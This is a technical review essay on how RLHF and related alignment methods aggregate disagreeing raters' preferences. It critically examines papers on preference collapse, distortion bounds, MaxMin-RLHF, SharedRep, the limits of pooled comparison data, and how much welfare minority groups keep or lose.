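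Applying the method directly damaged the models' writing. A language model can produce an enormous number of meaningless strings, and the new objective no longer keeps it close to the fluent text it started with. Perplexity, which is generally lower for more natural text, was about 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. One sample from Llama-2-7B ended up repeating the word "thank" over and over. The team therefore used a conditional version, which applies the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model and keeps the ordinary penalty for the rest.

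They tested the conditional version on a copy of the HH-RLHF dataset with 112,000 training examples. For pairs of sampled responses, they measured the divergence between the tuned model's relative probabilities and those implied by the reward model, where zero means a perfect match. The headline improvement over ordinary RLHF is 29% to 41%, but the two figures come from different models and values of k. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B at k = 1, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B at k = 10. For Llama-2-7B at k = 10, the improvement was only 13%.

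The results at k = 10 are hard to read as a gain for minorities. In these experiments, the team multiplied the reward model's scores by k before computing the target split, so at k = 10 a model that matched the target perfectly would turn a 70–30 division among raters into 99.98 to 0.02. They defend this as a way to calibrate a reward model whose scores are on the wrong scale. That is reasonable if the scores understate how one-sided people's preferences are. But they also say that reward models typically overfit their training comparisons, which would usually exaggerate the gaps between scores and call for a smaller k.

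The result at k = 1 avoids this problem and is better evidence that the method works. The remaining divergence of 1.57 is still large, though, and the conditional version's outputs had lower entropy than those of ordinary RLHF (0.79 compared with 1.05), so closer matching did not bring more variety. The experiments also compared the models only with a reward model, not with groups of people. The paper has no measurements of underrepresented groups, although Raheja and Pochhi cite it as showing that preference collapse disproportionately affects them.

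### Distortion and Nash learning

Matching the split would produce each response in proportion to its support, but it ignores how much people gain or lose. Distortion accounts for those gains and losses by dividing the best achievable average utility by the tuned model's average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* derives bounds on the highest distortion each method can produce in any population.

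The bounds depend on how sharply people choose. Each person values every response between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−c × (u(x) − u(y)))),

where u is that person's utility and c is the choice sharpness. (The paper writes it as β, the letter that DPO uses for 1/k, but c describes the raters and has nothing to do with tuning.) A small c means that people often pick the response they value less. The larger c is, the more reliably people pick the response they value more, and the less their choices reveal about how much they care.

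The paper also compares RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use scores. Nash learning treats tuning as a game between two copies of the model, in which each copy wins when people prefer its response to the other's. It settles on a model against which no other permitted model would win more than half of the comparisons. Without a limit on how far tuning can change the model, this is a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

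For large c, the worst-case distortions are roughly as follows.

| Method | Model may move freely | Model must stay near its starting behavior |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | between c and c²/4 | grows exponentially with c, or has no bound |
| Nash learning | c/2 | c/2 |
| Best guarantee any method can offer | c/2 | c/2 |

The exact figure for Nash learning is (c/2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c)), which is 1.08 at c = 1 and 2.53 at c = 5. The benchmark in the second column is the best model that stays equally close to the starting model. The results assume unlimited comparisons, the same c for everyone, and a model that can produce any mix of responses to a given prompt. The last row assumes one comparison per person. With more comparisons, the same limit still holds for the many voting rules that do not favor a response that loses every majority contest. Halpern and colleagues report that,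 under some structural conditions, two comparisons per rater can reveal which types of people make up the population, and a method that used this information could do better.

The limit of c/2 comes from a case in which a minority cares intensely. Take c = 5, and suppose about 20% of people value one response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The majority's preference is so weak that its members choose almost at random, while the minority nearly always picks its favorite, so the two effects cancel and every pair of responses splits 50–50. The minority's favorite has an average utility of 0.20 and every other response only 0.08, but the comparisons give no way to identify it. A representative pool doesn't help, because the data already reflect the population perfectly.

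RLHF's exponential growth comes from the opposite kind of failure, in which the model gives the response a tiny minority prefers and everyone else is worse off. Suppose, again with c = 5, that 97% of people value response C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Nearly all comparisons pit A or B against C. B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C, because the 3% strongly prefer it, while A wins only 3.2%, so B gets the higher score. If the starting model almost never gives C, tuning mostly shifts the model between A and B, and strong tuning makes it give B. Average utility is then 0.03, whereas always giving A would yield 0.19. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it compares A with B directly, and people choose A over B 71% of the time.

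This example works only if the compared responses differ greatly from the starting model's usual ones. In the standard pipeline, though, the starting model generates the responses that raters compare. *Distortion of AI Alignment* leaves open how badly RLHF can do in that case, and its only lower bound there is the one for a model that may move freely, which is about c for large c. The exponential result is therefore mainly a warning to developers who reuse comparisons collected on another model's outputs, and is weaker evidence about RLHF in general.

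### Average welfare and the minority

A better guarantee for average welfare does not imply better outcomes for minorities. When one response wins every majority contest, unrestricted Nash learning gives it every time. In the necklace example, the 40% who like long answers would never get one. In the job example, 55% of people want a firm recommendation. Nash learning always gives them one, while RLHF with a very large k always gives the open comparison. Nash learning achieves the best possible average utility in that example, 5.5 compared with 2.45 for RLHF, but the other 45% get 0 instead of the 3 they would get from RLHF.

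Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting behavior weakens this result but doesn't reverse it. With two responses, Nash learning with this penalty behaves like RLHF, except that the score gap is the majority's margin (0.2 for a 60–40 split) instead of the log-odds. If both responses start out equally likely and the penalty has the same weight as in RLHF at k = 10, the model would give the long necklace answer about 12% of the time, compared with 1.7% under RLHF. That is still well below 40%, and it falls toward zero as the developer weakens the penalty.

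Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the population as a whole but not its subgroups. In the version of the necklace example where the 40% value the short answer at 0.1 and the long one at 0.9, always giving the short answer has a distortion of 1.65 for the whole population. For the 40% alone, measured against the response they value most, the distortion is 9.

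Their own method extends the same worst-case guarantee to every group on a list drawn up in advance, even if the groups overlap. It does this by letting the model respond differently to members of different groups, so it requires data on each user's groups both in training and in use. They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Small groups remain at a disadvantage because the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to a group's share of the population. A group with 1% of users needs ten times as much total data as one with 10%.

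## Simulated populations: what separating groups achieves and what it requires

With real raters, researchers rarely know how many people hold each preference or how strongly they hold it. In a simulation they choose both, and they can make the rater pool match the population exactly. If the trained model still neglects the smaller group, recruitment can't be the reason. But simulations are less realistic, because a programmed group usually has one consistent taste of its own, whereas real groups overlap and their members disagree. This makes simulated groups easier to tell apart.

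### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single reward model with one for each group and tuned the language model for whichever group was worst off. The method infers the groups from raters' choices, so raters don't have to be labeled by group in advance. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, and then refits each model on the choices of its assigned raters. It repeats the assignment and refitting until the assignments settle.

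Tuning also goes in rounds. In each round, the method averages the scores each reward model gives the language model's responses, finds the group with the lowest average, and updates the language model to raise that group's score. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting behavior still applies.

The case for separate reward models is that a single model fit to pooled ratings matches a small group's preferences less closely than a large group's. Suppose 20% of raters pick short answers 90% of the time, and the other 80% pick them 30% of the time. The pooled rate is 42%, which is 48 points from the small group's rate and only 12 points from the large group's. With two groups, each group's distance from the pooled rate is always the difference between the two groups' rates multiplied by the other group's share of raters.

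From this, Chakraborty and colleagues derive a minimum loss for a group with distinctive preferences, measured against a model tuned for that group alone. This minimum is larger for smaller groups and grows with the square of the tilt strength k. The last step of the published proof leaves out a square, so the true guarantee is weaker, but it still rises as the group shrinks or k grows. They call this an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. The benchmark is demanding, though, because no single model can match the ideal models of two groups that want different things, so a model tuned by max-min also falls short of it.

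Their small experiment used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to continue movie reviews. They programmed 80% of the raters to prefer positive reviews and 20% to prefer short ones. With one reward model, the tuned GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. With MaxMin, it wrote reviews that were both positive and short. One review could satisfy both groups because the majority was indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment. The result shows that pooling can neglect a minority even when a model could serve it without making the majority worse off. It is weaker evidence about prompts like the necklace question, where serving one group better means serving the other worse.

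The larger experiment tuned Tulu2-7B, an open model, and used GPT-4 to simulate the raters. It had three pairs of groups with opposing preferences. In one pair, group A wanted answers an elementary school student could understand, and group B wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. The accuracies below come from that pair. The win rates are averages over all three pairs (author's calculation). They measure how often GPT-4, judging by a group's preferences, chose the tuned model's answer over the original model's.

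| Training (ratio of A to B) | Reward accuracy, A | Reward accuracy, B | Win rate, A | Win rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| One reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| One reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin | – | – | 56.6% | 57.2% |

The first four rows use the same method with different pools. Reward accuracy for group B drops by 22 points between 1:1 and 2:1, but by only 7 more between 2:1 and 10:1. This fits the earlier calculation that group shares matter most near an even split, because that is where the score on disputed prompts switches from favoring one group's choice to favoring the other's.

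The explanation these rows support depends on the population the model is meant to serve. If the two groups are equally common in that population, the 10:1 row shows the harm from recruiting an unrepresentative pool of raters. If ten out of eleven people belong to group A, the same row shows that a representative pool can produce a reward model that predicts group B's choices less accurately than chance.

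The comparison with MaxMin also mixes the effects of preference aggregation and rater composition. Chakraborty and colleagues ran their clustering on 60 raters split evenly between the groups, but compared the result with single-reward models trained at ratios of up to 10:1. Group B's win rate is 11.8 points higher under MaxMin than under a single reward at 10:1. Balancing the pool while keeping the single reward accounts for 7.5 of those points, leaving 4.3 for MaxMin. This division is only rough, because each win rate comes from 50 prompts and chance can move it by about 7 points.

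The even split also made the clustering easy. The method placed every rater correctly after four rounds, but each group had 30 training raters who followed a clear instruction. The experiment doesn't show whether the method could find a group of three. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a less demanding alternative, notes practical drawbacks, in that MaxMin has to train several reward models and balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

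### Is the worst-off group really worst off?

Max-min tuning does not make a model give answers in proportion to group size. In the necklace example, if both groups have equally wide score gaps and the starting odds are even, the tuned model gives each answer half the time, whether the people who like long answers are 40% of the population or 1%. A 1% group would then get its preferred answer 50 times as often as its share warrants. That may be right when the group faces serious harm, as in the Pell Grant example, but it is harder to defend for a matter of taste.

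The method also has to compare one group's scores with another's, but raters' choices give no basis for doing so. Under the Bradley-Terry model, choices determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model would not change its predictions, but that group would look better off whatever the language model did. Max-min tuning would then serve only the other group.

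Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this point in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Under mild conditions, a weighted sum of the groups' scores (plus a constant) is the only way to combine them that ranks responses identically under every set of scores consistent with the choices. This rules out max-min, so a developer who wants to use it has to decide separately when groups count as equally well off.

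Shirali and colleagues prefer the average score across users. This requires its own assumption, that people who choose more consistently care more. It also doesn't protect a minority whose members care no more than anyone else.

### When the worst-off group is also small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the movie-review experiment with minorities of 1% to 20%. MaxMin served the minority worse as its share fell, and came close to parity between the two groups only when the minority's share was about 20%.

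This is likely because each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, and the bound on its error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 1% group supplies 100, so its bound is about ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000. The method may correctly identify the small group as worst off and then tune the language model toward a poor estimate of what that group wants.

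Their alternative, SharedRep, assumes that groups share some tastes. It describes each group's reward as a mixture of a few traits, such as brevity or correctness. It learns the traits from everyone's comparisons and needs a group's own comparisons only to find its mixture, then tunes by max-min as before. Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound that depends on the size of the whole dataset instead of the group's part of it. That can't be strictly true for the smallest groups, because the method couldn't find the mixture of a group that supplied no comparisons.

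They tested both methods on three tasks: movie reviews, grade-school math problems and single-turn dialogue, where the model writes one reply. In the review task, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority's score was weighted 70% on positive sentiment and 30% on brevity. In the math task, the majority cared mostly about brevity and the minority mostly about step-by-step, Socratic explanation, and both gave correctness a 20% weight. The table shows the average score that the minority gave the tuned model's responses in the review and math tasks.

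| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Math, MaxMin | Math, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Max-min with true preferences | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

The last row comes from max-min tuning that used the groups' programmed preferences instead of estimates. It shows that the max-min objective could serve the minority much better than either method did, and that most of the shortfall comes from poor estimates of what the minority wants. In the review task, raising the minority's share from 1% to 20% closed only 38% of MaxMin's shortfall.

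SharedRep helped most when the minority was smallest. At a 5% share in the math task, it more than doubled the minority's score, and its responses beat those of the true-preference model 25% of the time, compared with 5% for MaxMin. But MaxMin did better in that task at 15% and 20%. Once a group supplies enough data of its own, assuming that it shares traits with others can hurt performance. The share at which MaxMin overtakes SharedRep is uncertain because the results are erratic. MaxMin's math score fell from 0.239 to 0.137 when the minority's share rose from 1% to 5%, which suggests that chance differences between training runs affected the scores.

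Both methods were tested under favorable conditions that a developer may not have. Mukherjee and colleagues assumed that the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, and suggested clustering when this information is missing. They also built the review and math tasks so that the groups shared a trait, which is the situation SharedRep is designed for.

Picking out the worst-off group takes data as well. When two groups are almost equally badly off, the number of comparisons that their analysis requires grows with the fourth power of one over the gap between them, so halving the gap multiplies the requirement by 16. (They measure the gap by how spread out each group's ideal responses are.)

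### Three equal groups and a baseline below chance

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for separating groups. They simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons over 20 prompts. One group preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical or formal answers of 40 to 60 words. Raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time.

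Their method, PA-RLHF, sorts raters into three clusters by the responses they preferred and trains a separate reward model for each. The team then measured how often the reward models matched the preferences of raters left out of training.

| Group | One shared reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 0, labeled a minority | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Mode 1, labeled the majority | 56.2% | 63.5% |
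| Mode 2, labeled a minority | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

Gopinadh and colleagues gave each programmed group 20 raters, so their experiment had no majority and can't support their conclusion that pooling lets majorities dominate. The group they call the majority is the one that the shared reward happened to fit best.

The baseline is also suspiciously weak. The shared reward was right on only 46.9% of comparisons, while guessing would be right on half. With three groups and two responses, at least two groups must favor the same response, assuming every group has a preference. A single score that always sided with them would agree with at least 60% of judgments, even allowing for the raters' inconsistency. Such a score is possible as long as the majority's preferences don't form a cycle. The baseline may have fit noise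 in its training data, since it had 768 inputs and only about 730 comparisons to learn from.

The narrower gap is weak evidence too. The test set contained roughly 240 comparisons, or about 80 per group, so the standard error of each group's accuracy is between 5 and 6 points. The 6.3-point fall in the gap could be chance, but the 21-point rise in overall accuracy is too large to be.

That rise came from giving each cluster its own reward model instead of a shared one. The team never tuned a language model, so it never had to reconcile the groups' preferences. A developer who used the three rewards would have to either work out which cluster each user belongs to or combine the rewards to tune one model for everyone, which brings back the aggregation problem. The experiment shows that separate rewards can predict opposed tastes better than one poorly fitted reward, but it does not show that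 a single language model can serve those tastes more fairly.

### What pooled comparisons cannot reveal

All these methods require data showing which judgments came from the same rater or group. Many reward models learn from pooled comparisons, which record the prompt, the two responses and the choice, but not who made it. Several results show that even unlimited comparisons of this kind lack information that a better method would need.

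Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons. Their proof uses two imaginary populations in which response A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, response B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average is +1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1. Half the people choose B in each population, so the comparison data are identical. An algorithm therefore has to rank A and B the same way for both populations, and it is wrong about at least one.

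Labeling the raters would not solve this problem. Even if the developer knew which half each rater belonged to, the two populations would produce the same data, because in both, one half would always choose B and the other would always choose A. Labels can show how strong preferences are only if people sometimes choose the response they like less, and do so less often when more is at stake, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

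Pooled data can also hide the size of a minority. Suppose 60% of pooled choices favor the short necklace answer. It could be that 60% of people always choose it and 40% never do, or that 80% choose it three times out of four and 20% never do. Both fit the data equally well, but the group that never chooses it is twice as large in the first case. *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a paper for ICML 2026, argues more generally that when groups disagree, pooled pairs cannot separately determine the groups' shares and what each group prefers.

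The paper illustrates the problem by simulating two groups with opposed preferences over five attributes of a response. A model fitted to both groups together gave almost no weight to any attribute, because the opposed preferences canceled out. Its mean squared error was only 0.008 overall but 0.06 to 0.07 within each group. If these are errors in predicted choice probabilities, the typical error was about 9 percentage points overall and about 25 within each group. In another test, the ratio of within-group error to overall error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the groups' preferences moved further apart. A developer who checked only the overall fit would miss these within-group errors. The paper therefore recommends that researchers publish group shares and within-group results, along with estimates of how much the data leave undetermined and how far the conclusions depend on the assumed mix of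 groups.

Raheja and Pochhi report a related result by Qin and colleagues, that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of rater and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. MaxMin did find its simulated groups from pairwise choices alone, but its data included many choices from each rater and recorded which rater made each one. A ranking of three responses similarly links choices to one rater, because it amounts to three comparisons by the same person.

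### How much rater information a method needs

Shirali and colleagues worked out what a developer can do with different amounts of rater information. Their target is the average score across users. They assume that each type of user has its own scores and chooses according to a formula such as Bradley-Terry. Without rater information, a developer cannot learn the ranking by average score, even with this assumption and unlimited data.

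The least demanding improvement is to collect pairs of judgments from the same person, without recording who the person is or what group they belong to. Unlike pooled judgments, these pairs can show how much raters differ. In the earlier pool, 60% of choices favor the short necklace answer. If every rater picks it six times in ten, a randomly chosen rater will pick it on two separate occasions 36% of the time. If 60% of raters always pick it and the rest never do, the figure is 60%.

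Shirali and colleagues use this measure to correct DPO. Standard DPO treats the average of people's choice probabilities as though it were the choice probability of an average person. That is accurate when everyone is alike but not when people differ widely. The correction adds an estimate of the resulting error, based on how much people's score differences vary. In a small simulation with three types of user, standard DPO favored compromise responses, while the corrected version moved toward the responses with the highest average score. The correction is approximate, so even unlimited data would not make it exact.

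An exact method needs much more. Suppose one member of every type judges each pair of responses, and all types are equally common. Let d be the amount by which a given type scores response B above response A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that this type picks B are exp(d), so

chance that all types pick B / chance that all types pick A = exp(sum of d over all types).

The sum is the average difference multiplied by the number of types, so a developer can learn the average score by training only on pairs that every type judged the same way.

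The developer can't do better by adding the remaining pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this kind that trains the language model directly and reaches the right answer in the limit must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. This can exclude most of the data. If every type independently picked the same response 60% of the time, three types would agree on 28% of pairs, and ten types on only 0.6%.

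They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF prompts, with new labels from three simulated types of rater who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The tuned model's ranking agreed with the true average score in 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. For reward models, the figures were 93.9% and 89.6%. But they kept drawing new judgments for each pair until all three types agreed, so they never had to discard a pair. With a fixed number of real judgments, the method would have had less data than ordinary DPO, and the gain might have disappeared.

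Shirali and colleagues suggest a more practical method for when the developer knows each rater's type. The developer trains a reward model for each type, averages their scores, relabels the data with the average, and then runs ordinary DPO. This uses every judgment, but each type has to supply enough judgments to train its own reward model.

### What changes when the developer separates groups

Under a single reward, a group's share of the pool affects which side the model takes. It no longer has this effect when the developer fits a separate reward for each group and chooses the groups' weights openly. A developer could recruit equal numbers from a 5% group and a 95% group and still weight them 5 to 95 when combining their scores. Pool composition then matters mainly because it determines how accurately the developer knows each group's preferences.

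For that purpose, the number of judgments a group supplies matters more than its share of the total. A 1% share of a million comparisons is 10,000, which may be plenty, but 1% of 5,000 is only 50. A small representative pool can therefore contain too few judgments from a small group for better aggregation to work well, and a developer may have to recruit more of that group than its share of the population. Methods that combine data across groups, such as SharedRep, reduce this need only to the extent that the group's tastes resemble other people's.

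The developer must also be able to tell who belongs to the group. Suppose 5% of raters hold a minority taste and everyone follows their own group's taste 85% of the time. The developer already knows both tastes and assigns each rater to the one that fits their choices better. With one judgment per rater, 77% of the people assigned to the minority would actually belong to the majority. With five judgments each, the figure would be 34%, and with fifteen, about 1%. These numbers assume that the groups disagree on every prompt. Real groups agree on many prompts, so sorting their members would take more judgments.

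Recording each rater's group avoids this sorting, but only if the recorded groups are the ones that disagree. If a taste is equally common in every demographic group, the developer would have to identify the raters who hold it from repeated judgments by each rater.

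## Experiments that keep the raters and change how disagreement is handled

Recorded judgments from real people allow a more direct test of the aggregation claim than programmed raters, which disagree only where a researcher has set them to. Researchers can keep the same judgments, change how the method handles conflicts among them, and compare the results.

### Can a reward model tell a split pair from an agreed one?

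Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of rater disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 into ten categories within four classes: vague prompts, response style, refusals and errors. They worked from the individual ratings because the public release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with the most disagreement. Length was a common cause, as were format (20% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2) and vague prompts (20% and 22%). In another 20% of the MultiPref cases, both responses refused the request and raters differed over which refusal was better. A developer can correct an error or clarify a vague prompt, but two people who like different formats will still disagree after reading both responses carefully.

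The team then trained reward models, starting from the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some were trained on one merged label per pair, and others on every rater's label separately. One of the models trained on merged labels predicted helpfulness scores on the raters' 1-to-5 scale. The table shows how far apart its scores were for the two responses in HelpSteer2 pairs it had not seen.

| Type of pair | Average score gap |
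|---|---|
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Raters split, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| All split pairs | 1.22 |
| Most raters called it a tie | 0.86 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models are about as decisive on split pairs as on agreed ones. That slightly overstates these figures, because the average gap between the two responses' scores for all split pairs lies halfway between the averages for clear preferences and ties. But the gap was wider for the most sharply divided pairs. The gap measures only how decisively the model favored one response, so it doesn't show that the model sided with the majority.

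Training on every rater's label made the models' predictions less confident overall. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, the average probability that the Bradley-Terry model gave to its preferred response fell from 0.79 to 0.67. But the models still couldn't distinguish pairs that would divide people from pairs that wouldn't. The team measured this by the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen, sharply split pair a narrower gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair, where guessing would score 0.5. After training on every label, the Bradley-Terry models scored 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2.

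Keeping every label helped less than theory predicts. A perfect Bradley-Terry fit gives closely split pairs a smaller score gap than lopsided ones, but a real reward model has to estimate the gap for new responses from their text, and the features that divide raters may also push scores apart. For example, a model that has learned to reward length will score a 356-word answer far above a 53-word one, even if people are evenly divided between them.

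The team's alternative predicts both an average score and a variance for each response. For any two responses, these predictions give a bell curve of opinions about how much better the first is than the second. The method counts a difference above 1.5 as a strong preference for the first response and a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, with similar ranges for the other verdicts. It then trains the model to match the share of raters who gave each verdict. Suppose response A leads by 0.5 on average. If opinions have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2% of people strongly prefer A and almost nobody strongly prefers B. If the standard deviation is 2, about 31% strongly prefer A and 16% strongly prefer B.

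This model scored 0.615 on MultiPref at picking out split pairs. A related model, which predicts the share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5, scored 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Both predicted individual raters' choices about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models trained on every label (66.4% against 64.8% on MultiPref, and 65.9% against 67.8% on HelpSteer2). The same judgments therefore contained information about disagreement that a single score lost, which supports the aggregation claim. The improvement is modest, since the MultiPref model still gets nearly four in ten of these comparisons the wrong way round.

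Zhang and colleagues did not tune a language model on any of these rewards, so they can't say how much a minority would gain. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* did tune models, and compared majority voting with keeping every rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing split pairs from training or handling them separately. Removing the necklace pairs would leave long answers about as common as they were in the starting model, and that share might be far from 40%.

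Disagreement can also disappear when developers evaluate a finished model. Many use another language model as a judge, and Zhang and colleagues found that such a judge picked a winner about as often when raters disagreed about a pair of MultiPref responses (73.8%) as when they agreed (73.1%). When raters disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who selects models by such scores could favor one side of a dispute even after training on a reward that represents both.

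Modeling raters separately doesn't always help. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tried this on HateXplain, a dataset of posts labeled for hate speech, and found that it widened the agreement gap on borderline posts. The study did not test RLHF.

### When raters accept more than one response

Someone who would be happy with either necklace answer still has to pick one if the form doesn't allow ties. The data then show a disagreement that matters little to that person. *Hidden Consensus* examined this possibility by asking people in Malaysia to judge each response separately. One of its examples is the date of the country's independence. People may accept either 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

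The study used 107 prompts on Malaysian topics such as religion, language and work. Three language models each wrote one response to every prompt. For each prompt, three of the 20 participants marked each response as acceptable or not, and could accept all three or none. Participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. Keeping only the most accepted response would discard others that a majority also accepted.

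The 79% figure mostly reflects how readily participants accepted responses, and it gives little evidence of whether particular groups favored particular answers. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If each acceptance were independent and had that probability, at least two of three participants would accept a response 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such responses.

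A rule that keeps one winner is also harsher than Bradley-Terry fitting, which gives every response a score. If two responses are equally popular and equally common in the starting model, the tuned model produces them equally often at any k. The study reports that one set of responses appeared dominant because it won 57 prompts, even though another set had more acceptances in total. But 44 prompts had no unique winner, so the number of wins depends heavily on how ties were broken.

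*Hidden Consensus* argues that forced choices can produce an artificial winner, but none of its participants were forced to choose, so it can't show how much disagreement comes from forced choices. *ToxiREX* (2026), a study of toxicity labels for online comments, comes closer to measuring this. Its annotators first gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After the team corrected errors and counted different answers as agreement when annotators called them equally correct, agreement was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings of a comment. Correcting errors accounts for part of the rise, and labeling a comment differs from choosing between two responses, so the size of the effect in preference data remains uncertain.

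If many people find both responses acceptable, majority dominance does less harm than the frequency ratio suggests. It most harms people who find the winning response unacceptable. However, a person can accept both responses and still strongly prefer one.

### Gains and losses for individual people

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) estimates how different ways of combining preferences would affect each person. It uses people's choices about who should receive a kidney, where a charity should send donated food, whom to save in trolley problems, and which of two language model responses is better.

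They assumed linear utility, which means that a person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of its features. In the kidney data, the features include the years of life a patient would gain and the years the patient has waited. For language model responses, software converted the text into 15 numerical features. The team estimated each person's weights from that person's own choices, using a Bradley-Terry model. For a choice between A and B, a person's welfare is

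(utility of A − utility of B) × (probability that the model gives A − 1/2),

averaged over all the choices the model faces. A welfare of zero means that the person does as well as if a coin flip settled every choice, and a negative figure means that the person does worse.

The team compared several rules. The utilitarian optimum always gives the option with the higher average utility. A random dictatorship picks a random person for each prompt and gives that person's preferred option. Their version of RLHF fits one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's pooled choices and gives each option as often as the model predicts. This version corresponds to k = 1 with even starting odds, so it omits the magnification that a larger k causes.

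The next table (author's calculation) applies the welfare measure to two earlier examples. In the necklace example, everyone gains 1 unit from the answer they prefer. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of students lose 1 unit from the aid information and the other 20% gain 10. In both, everyone always chooses the option they value more, and the starting odds are even. Under these conditions, RLHF at k = 1 gives the same result as a random dictatorship.

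| Example and group | Utilitarian optimum | Random dictatorship, or RLHF at k = 1 | RLHF at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necklace, majority (60%) | +0.50 | +0.10 | +0.48 |
| Necklace, minority (40%) | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Necklace, average | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| Pell Grant, majority (80%) | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.50 |
| Pell Grant, minority (20%) | +5.00 | −3.00 | −5.00 |
| Pell Grant, average | +0.60 | −0.36 | −0.60 |

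When everyone cares equally, the utilitarian optimum is as one-sided as strong tuning, while a random dictatorship protects the minority but somewhat lowers average welfare. When the minority has much more at stake, only the utilitarian optimum serves it. For example, giving the aid information in proportion to its support, as a random dictatorship does, leaves low-income students worse off than a coin flip would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare in cases like this, but they find no pattern that extreme in their four datasets.

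The utilitarian optimum, RLHF and random dictatorship all left some people with negative welfare in the Community Alignment data, which contain 2,387 people's choices between language model responses. Making people's simulated choices more consistent widened the gap between the best-off and the worst-off under all three rules. When choices were highly consistent, welfare varied least under random dictatorship in all four datasets, with RLHF a distant second. This agrees with the necklace rows of the table, where proportional treatment removes most of the majority's gain and most of the minority's loss.

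The team's 26.0% figure for the Community Alignment data is the share of average welfare that a random dictatorship loses relative to the utilitarian optimum, not RLHF's loss. The two losses would be equal if people always chose the option they valued more, each person supplied the same share of the judgments on every pair, and the model faced the same pairs that people had judged. Those conditions did not hold in the data, since welfare varied more under RLHF than under the random dictatorship.

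| Dataset | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Average majority margin | Accuracy of linear utility on new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food donation | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The loss is larger where people are more evenly divided, because a random dictatorship then goes against the majority more often. Some of this apparent division may be estimation error, especially for the trolley problems. The fitted utilities for those problems had an average log loss of 1.005 on new choices, worse than the 0.693 from guessing. A more flexible form of utility predicted choices better on both measures only in the kidney data, where it barely changed the welfare results.

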